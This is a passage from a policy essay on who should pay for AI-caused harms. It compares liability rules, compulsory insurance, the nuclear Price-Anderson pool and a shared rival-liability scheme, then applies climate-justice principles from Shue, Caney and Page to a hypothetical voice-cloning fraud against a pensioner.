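The developer chooses the basic measures because it can lose no more than $5 billion, however bad the catastrophe is. Comprehensive measures would be best for everyone, but the developer would choose them only if it had more than about $37.5 billion to lose. That is less than a fifth of the possible harm, so a developer doesn't need to be able to pay for all the harm to choose comprehensive measures.

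Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability here, because a careful developer may owe nothing. On these figures, that advantage depends on which measures courts accept as reasonable care. If they accepted the advanced measures, the developer would spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million expected cost of the basic measures. If they required the comprehensive measures, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and it would do better to take the basic measures and risk bankruptcy.

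Developers vary in their ability to pay. Character.AI, whose customers chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after families sued it over the suicides of teenagers who used its service. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The lawsuits were only one cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and had spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year.

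Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts Character.AI's debts at more than $50 million. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property, less than half of those debts. The families suing the company may get little, although the early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address how the bankruptcy would treat their lawsuits.

Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026), though other reports give higher figures. The company raised about $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It could easily refund the father's $8,000, or all $80 million lost to the frauds in the example. A $200 billion catastrophe would be much harder to pay for,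 because the share price would collapse just as the company needed to sell shares. Anthropic also keeps its models on its own servers, so the companies with the most money are not necessarily those whose software is hardest to recall.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil proposes that the law require developers to insure against the harm they might do. The insurer pays victims if the developer cannot, and charges more for riskier behaviour. Suppose the law required the $5 billion developer to buy a further $45 billion of cover. If premiums matched the risk, the insurer would charge $450 million with basic measures and $45 million with comprehensive ones. Including the cost of the measures and the developer's own expected loss, the developer would face a total of $510 million with basic measures and $250 million with comprehensive ones, so it would choose the comprehensive measures. This assumes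 that the insurer can check the measures and judge how well they work.

It also assumes that somebody will sell the policy, but insurers have been moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered general liability forms that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association for insurance agents, expected insurers to adopt them quickly. One form applies to harm a product does after its sale, and Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* considers it particularly relevant to companies that sell AI products. The insurer Berkley has gone further with what it calls an "absolute" exclusion.

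These exclusions are optional, and some losses involving AI may still fall under cyber or property policies, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a specialist who expects some insurers to cover the risk for an extra premium. But covering a $45 billion catastrophe is very different from covering a firm's chatbot. A law requiring insurance that nobody sells would in effect ban the product.

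### The nuclear pool

American nuclear power faced the same difficulty in the 1950s, when no insurer would cover the worst accident a reactor might have. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combines private insurance with a promise by all reactor owners to pay after an accident at any one of them. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the federal nuclear regulator, gives the current sums:

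1. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.
2. If an accident does more harm than that, every owner pays an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, this raises about $15 billion.
3. If a court decides that even this may not be enough, each owner can owe another 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor. The total then comes to more than $16 billion.
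4. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more.

If an accident did $5 billion of harm, insurance would pay $500 million and reactor owners would pay the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so collecting the owners' share would take about two years. Collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years.

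No American nuclear accident has used up the private insurance. The worst, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so the scheme is untested for accidents that exceed that insurance. It also caps what owners owe, which gives them less reason to prevent accidents whose damage would exceed the cap. The United States relies on inspectors and licences to prevent those accidents, and AI has no equivalent regulator.

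### Making rivals cover the shortfall

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a liability pool with no fixed cap for the most advanced AI companies. He cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. No AI company could pay for a catastrophe as costly as the pandemic.

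Under his scheme, a court first finds a company liable in the ordinary way. The company pays until it has nothing left, and its rivals then pay any remaining damages, each in proportion to its own riskiness. A formula would estimate riskiness from factors such as the computing power a company uses, the number of parameters in its models and its AI revenue. The scheme is modeled on American state funds that make surviving insurers pay the customers of one that has failed.

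In the $200 billion example, the failed developer pays $5 billion and leaves a shortfall of $195 billion. Three rivals with risk shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would owe $97.5 billion, $58.5 billion and $39 billion, so they would want to prevent the catastrophe. If the developer moved from basic to comprehensive measures, the rivals' combined expected bill would fall from $1.95 billion to $195 million. The change would cost the developer only $145 million, net of the fall in its own expected loss. The rivals could pay for it, share their safety research or insist on audits. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law to allow such agreements.

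Spreading the cost could encourage carelessness, since rivals would pay for part of a company's mistakes. Friedman's main answer is that a company would lose everything before its rivals pay anything. He worries that this could destroy a company close to a breakthrough in safety, so he also considers lower thresholds, with the rivals' money as a loan that the company must repay. He points out that when a company cannot pay, victims already bear the cost of its carelessness.

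The formula is a weak point because it relies on revenue and computing power, which measure a company's size better than its care. A large, careful company could therefore owe more than a small, reckless one. The scheme would also give established companies a reason to keep newcomers out, and some might justify doing so on safety grounds.

### When the capability has many makers

These three remedies suit a harm that a few known companies might cause, such as a break-in by agents running on a developer's own servers, where the developer can be identified from the logs and has a business to protect. Voice fraud is different, as the four makers in the earlier table show.

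If a government made insurance a condition of selling AI services, A and B would have to buy it. The requirement would not reach C, which sells nothing and can publish its weights from anywhere. If C did buy a policy, the insurer would pay only after a court had linked a fraud to C's program. No insurer would cover the frauds that existing copies of the program are bound to assist.

The nuclear pool depends on features that software lacks. An accident happens at one reactor, so it is clear whose it was, and an owner that refused to pay its share could lose its licence to operate. Copies of C's program keep working whether or not C has a licence.

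Friedman's pool starts to pay only once a court has held a company liable, and he acknowledges that it would have little effect if courts rarely do. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* leaves the choice of member companies to his longer paper, but the number of members affects whether any of them would act. With four equal rivals, each would save about $439 million in expected costs if the developer took comprehensive measures, so any one of them would be willing to spend $145 million to bring that about. With 200 equal rivals, each would save less than $9 million and would wait for the others to act. In either case, the rivals could do little about weights that a member had already published.

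A pool could avoid the question of whose program the thief had used, as the vaccine fund avoids the question of who was careless. But in the example it could collect only from A and B, and if it charged by revenue, A would pay most of the bill. A would then pay for thefts committed with C's program, although A's own checks had kept out nearly all the thieves.

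## What is fair when the cheapest payer did not cause the harm

A careful company that has to pay for thefts committed with a rival's program can object that it did nothing wrong, and so can a bank that refunds a defrauded customer. Under the economic test, whoever can prevent the most harm for the least money should pay. For voice fraud that is often a bank, although the bank neither made the software nor wanted it made. The bank's ability to prevent fraud at low cost is a good reason to make it act, but doesn't settle who should bear the final cost.

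Philosophers have mostly argued about such final costs in connection with climate change. In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), the philosopher Henry Shue wrote that the most efficient arrangement is sometimes fair, but that people often have to choose between efficiency and fairness. The debate that followed centered on three principles for who should pay: those who caused the harm, those who benefited from it, and those who can afford to.

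### A pensioner, a hobbyist and a free program

In an imagined case, a 79-year-old woman loses $6,000, most of her savings, to a caller using a copy of her grandson's voice. The thief is abroad and nobody will find him. He used an altered version of a voice model that a small company had published for anyone to download. The original copied a voice only after the speaker had read a sentence aloud to show consent. A hobbyist removed that check to recreate the voice of a friend who could no longer speak, and posted the altered version online for free. An audiobook publisher also uses it and saves $50,000 a year. The woman's bank did everything the law required, but it could have stopped the payment by phoning her.

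### Those who caused the harm

Shue begins with the rule that children should clean up their own mess. The rule discourages them from making messes that cost more than they are worth, and it is fair. Someone who benefits from an activity and leaves others with the cost, without their consent, gains at their expense. Shue concludes that they may demand that he bear extra burdens in future, at least as large as the advantage he took. This goes further than the "polluter pays" principle that rich countries adopted in 1974, which he reads as requiring only that prices cover the cost of future pollution.

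In the pensioner's case, the thief should pay first, followed by the hobbyist, who removed the check, and the company, which could have foreseen that somebody would. Dividing the $6,000 between them is difficult. Simon Caney's *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005) distinguishes two versions of the polluter principle. In one, each polluter pays for the damage his own acts caused. In the other, polluters as a group pay for the damage they caused together, in proportion to what each emitted. Only the group version works for the climate, because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory. It would also suit copied software, except that one voice program may help far more thieves than another, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it.

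Suppose the company had published its model years earlier, when it had no reason to expect this kind of fraud. Shue would still make it pay. He thinks it unfair to punish people for harm they could not foresee, for example with double or triple damages, but fair to make them repair it. Anyone who says "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up" is treating the other person as a servant. Caney sees no clear reason why it should be right to send the ignorant a large bill if it is wrong to punish them, and he thinks Shue considers only the victim's side. Caney would pass the loss to people who are better off rather than leave it with the victim, so the two disagree about whether the company or richer strangers should refund the pensioner.

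Ignorance becomes a weaker excuse over time. Caney holds people responsible for excessive greenhouse gas emissions since 1990, by which time the danger was widely known. Voice-cloning fraud is now well documented, so neither a company that publishes a voice-cloning model in 2026 nor a hobbyist who removes its consent check can plead ignorance.

The hobbyist may have no money. Caney thinks a very poor polluter should not have to pay, but should pay if he later becomes rich. By that reasoning, the hobbyist would not have to pay until he could afford to.

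### Those who benefited

In Caney's definition, people who gain from a policy that others pursued have a duty, if it helped to harm third parties, to stop pursuing it themselves or to help those it harmed. Shue uses a similar idea to answer Europeans who say that they did not burn the nineteenth century's coal. A child born in Belgium in 1975 could expect better medical care, food and schooling than one born in Bangladesh that year, largely because Belgium had industrialised.

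In *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens*, the political theorist Edward Page (2011) compares rich countries to people who receive interest on stolen property. These people did not steal it, but they are indirectly at fault if they keep enjoying the income and do nothing for the owner. Their duty ends when they have put the injustice right or spent the whole benefit on doing so. Page (2012) defends this principle more fully in *Give it up for climate change*. Under it, the audiobook publisher would owe something to the program's victims, but never more than it had saved.

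The usual objection is that people should not have to pay for benefits they never asked for. This is a weak objection in the publisher's case, because the publisher chose to download the program. It is much stronger for people who pay slightly less for audiobooks, and the pensioner may be one of them.

Caney raises the difficulty that people alive today would not exist without the industrial revolution, because different couples would have met and had different children, so it did not make today's people better off. Page replies that countries would still exist, and that what matters is who holds the benefits. The problem hardly arises for software that spread within a few years, since the publisher was in business before the program existed. The publisher's savings are also easier to measure than the share of a country's wealth that came from fossil fuels.

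The comparison with stolen property is harder to apply to the voice model. In Page's argument, the rich countries took more than their fair share of what the atmosphere can absorb. But if publishing the model did more good than harm, the publisher gained from a reasonable act, even though a thief later abused the model. It is then much less clear that the publisher owes anyone anything.

### Those who can afford it

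To argue that the better-off should pay more, Shue imagines three people who earn $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year in a place where nobody can survive on less than $750. If each gives a third of his income to a common project, the richest gives ten times as much as the poorest. But the poorest can't live on his remaining $600, while the others manage easily. Shue therefore thinks that the rate, as well as the amount, should normally rise with income. Critics say this discourages people from earning more. He answers that people need some incentive but not an unlimited one, and that the right amount depends on the case.

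In the pensioner's case, the bank has by far the most money, and it will say that it did nothing wrong. Caney replies with an example from the philosopher Peter Singer, in which someone who finds a child face down in a puddle has a duty to pull her out, even though he didn't push her in. The example supports a duty to act, but it is less helpful for deciding who should bear the final cost. If the rescuer ruins his coat and the person who pushed the child is standing nearby, most people would expect that person to replace it.

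Page objects that a rule based only on wealth ignores how people became wealthy. Between 1900 and 2004, Germany emitted about 890 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each person living there in 2007, and Australia emitted about 580. Australians were slightly richer on average, so under this rule they would owe more per person. Likewise, two equally rich AI developers would owe the same even if one had tested its models carefully and the other had published its models untested.

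### Where the answers agree

| Party | Caused the harm | Benefited | Can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Yes, but out of reach | Yes, but out of reach | Unknown |
| Hobbyist | Yes | No | No |
| Company that published the model | Yes, though perhaps excusably | Only if the release helped its business | Perhaps |
| Audiobook publisher | No | Yes, up to its savings | Partly |
| Bank | No | Hardly | Yes |
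| Pensioner | No | Hardly | No |

Under all three principles, someone other than the pensioner should bear the $6,000, though American law would probably leave it with the pensioner. If a large company had published the model to attract customers to its paid services, that company should pay under all three. The principles differ most on the hobbyist, who did a good deal to cause the harm but gained nothing and can't pay, and on the bank, which can pay but neither caused the harm nor gained from it.

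Page and Caney both combine principles. Page would first excuse those too poor to pay, then divide the cost among the rest by how much each contributed to the harm, and finally adjust the shares for how much each gained. That excuses the pensioner and the hobbyist and charges the company that published the model. But if that company has no money either, nobody left contributed to the harm, and the scheme has no obvious payer. Caney avoids this problem by charging those who caused the harm where possible and having the most advantaged pay for the rest, including harm by people who cannot be made to pay. He also wants the most advantaged to build institutions that make it harder to escape payment in future. His approach is better suited than Page's to a capability that has already spread, because most of the people who caused the harm will be unreachable or poor.

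Caney uses "the most advantaged" to mean affluent people, not affluent countries or firms, so a tax on high incomes would follow his idea more closely than a charge on the bank.

### Who pays in the end

A company passes on a charge to its customers through higher prices, to its shareholders through lower profits or to its workers through lower wages. Suppose a refund rule costs every bank $6 a year for each customer. Each bank can add about $6 to its fees because its rivals face the same cost. If only one careless bank owes the money, it loses customers when it raises its fees, so its shareholders bear most of the cost. Charges for fault therefore tend to stay with the company at fault, while customers mostly pay for charges on a whole industry.

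The pensioner is one of those customers, so she helps to pay for refunds. If she lives on $15,000 a year, a $6 fee takes ten times as large a share of her income as it takes from someone who earns $150,000. This is harsher on her than the flat rate that Shue criticised, which takes the same share of everyone's income. The bank could charge by the size of each transfer instead.

Who ends up paying a charge on developers depends on how it is set. A monthly charge per user makes each user more expensive to serve, which raises prices. A single charge for an old release doesn't change the cost of serving the next customer, so competition will usually keep prices where they were and shareholders will pay. If the developer has few rivals and can raise its prices anyway, today's customers pay for a release they may have had nothing to do with. Caney objected to a similar arrangement for the climate,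 in which present polluters would also pay for the emissions of dead ones. A developer that gives its software away has no price to raise, so its owners or donors pay, or the project closes.

The cost of a levy on the whole AI industry would therefore fall mostly on people who use AI services. Legislators may intend to charge those who caused the harm, but the levy in effect charges those who benefit from AI. General taxes also fall on people who have never used AI. An income tax with rising rates comes closest to charging those who can afford it, while a sales tax takes a larger share of income from poor households, because they spend most of what they earn.

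### Countries that had no say

The companies that publish the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and American, and people in Kenya or Nepal had no say in their release. A government may judge a release acceptable because its banks check payments and its companies repair software quickly, but a thief can use the same model against people in a country where neither is true.

The economic test disadvantages poor countries because it measures harm in money. Suppose a bank's monitoring system costs $2 million a year and would protect 20,000 customers. In a rich country, where each customer would have lost $6,000, the system saves $120 million and passes the test. In a poor country, where each would have lost $60, it saves $1.2 million and fails, even if $60 is a month's income.

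Shue's third rule of fairness applies when some people lack the essentials and others have far more than enough. In that case, nobody should ask the poor to make sacrifices, not even to cover the cost of their own cooperation. He compares rich countries that want help with the climate to a man who asks a starving person to stop looking for food and mend the man's roof. Rich countries will want poorer ones to secure servers that attackers use to reach other targets, and to close call centres that defraud foreigners. By Shue's reasoning, the rich countries should pay for that work.

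One of his arguments is weaker when applied to AI. He answered the claim that poor countries also gained from industrialisation by saying that they had mostly been charged for what they received. Open-weight models are free, and a hospital or start-up in a poor country can gain a lot from them. That benefit is a reason to release them, but it doesn't help a pensioner there who has lost a month's income.

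### The climate fund for loss and damage

Governments have tried to pay poorer countries for a harm that others mostly caused. They agreed to set up the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage at the UN climate talks in 2022 and put it into operation a year later. Contributions are voluntary. Climate Funds Update (2026) counted about $661 million in pledges at the 2023 talks and only about $144 million over the next two years.

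*Global loss and damage fund may dry up by 2027*, an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, reports that the fund had received $448 million of the $822 million pledged. The magazine put the need at $400 billion a year, so the pledges would cover about 0.2% of one year's need. More than half of the money received is already set aside for a first round of grants worth $250 million, which the fund's board described in its report to the UN climate body (UNFCCC, 2025). According to Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, the board heard that it could expect about $48 million more in 2026, $55 million in 2027 and $26 million in 2028.

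Rich and poor countries argued about the fund again at the climate talks in Antalya, which ended on 22 November 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* that the poorest countries wanted a text calling on developed countries to provide substantial new grants. A later draft only encouraged efforts to raise more money, and the final text dropped even the mention of adequate and predictable resources. A separate fund that helps countries adapt to climate change received only $50.2 million in new pledges at the talks, with none from the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy or Australia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations*.

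The loss and damage fund is also slow. After floods in Nepal and China in August 2026, its board held an extraordinary meeting and provisionally set aside $21.6 million to test a way for countries to apply outside the normal period. China wanted a deadline for permanent rapid-payment rules, so that the next disaster would not need another special meeting. The final text mentions the issue only indirectly. An AI fund this slow would be little use to a hospital that needed money immediately after an attacker locked its systems.

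A levy would be more dependable than pledges. For every $100 billion of AI revenue, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, more than the climate fund expects in new money in 2026 or 2027. But legislatures would have to pass it and agree to spend the money abroad, and many of these governments have given the climate fund very little.

Defences against AI misuse can help more countries than flood defences can. A sea wall in the Netherlands doesn't protect anyone in Bangladesh, but a software fix that rich countries pay for also helps poorer ones, as long as someone there has the time and training to install it.
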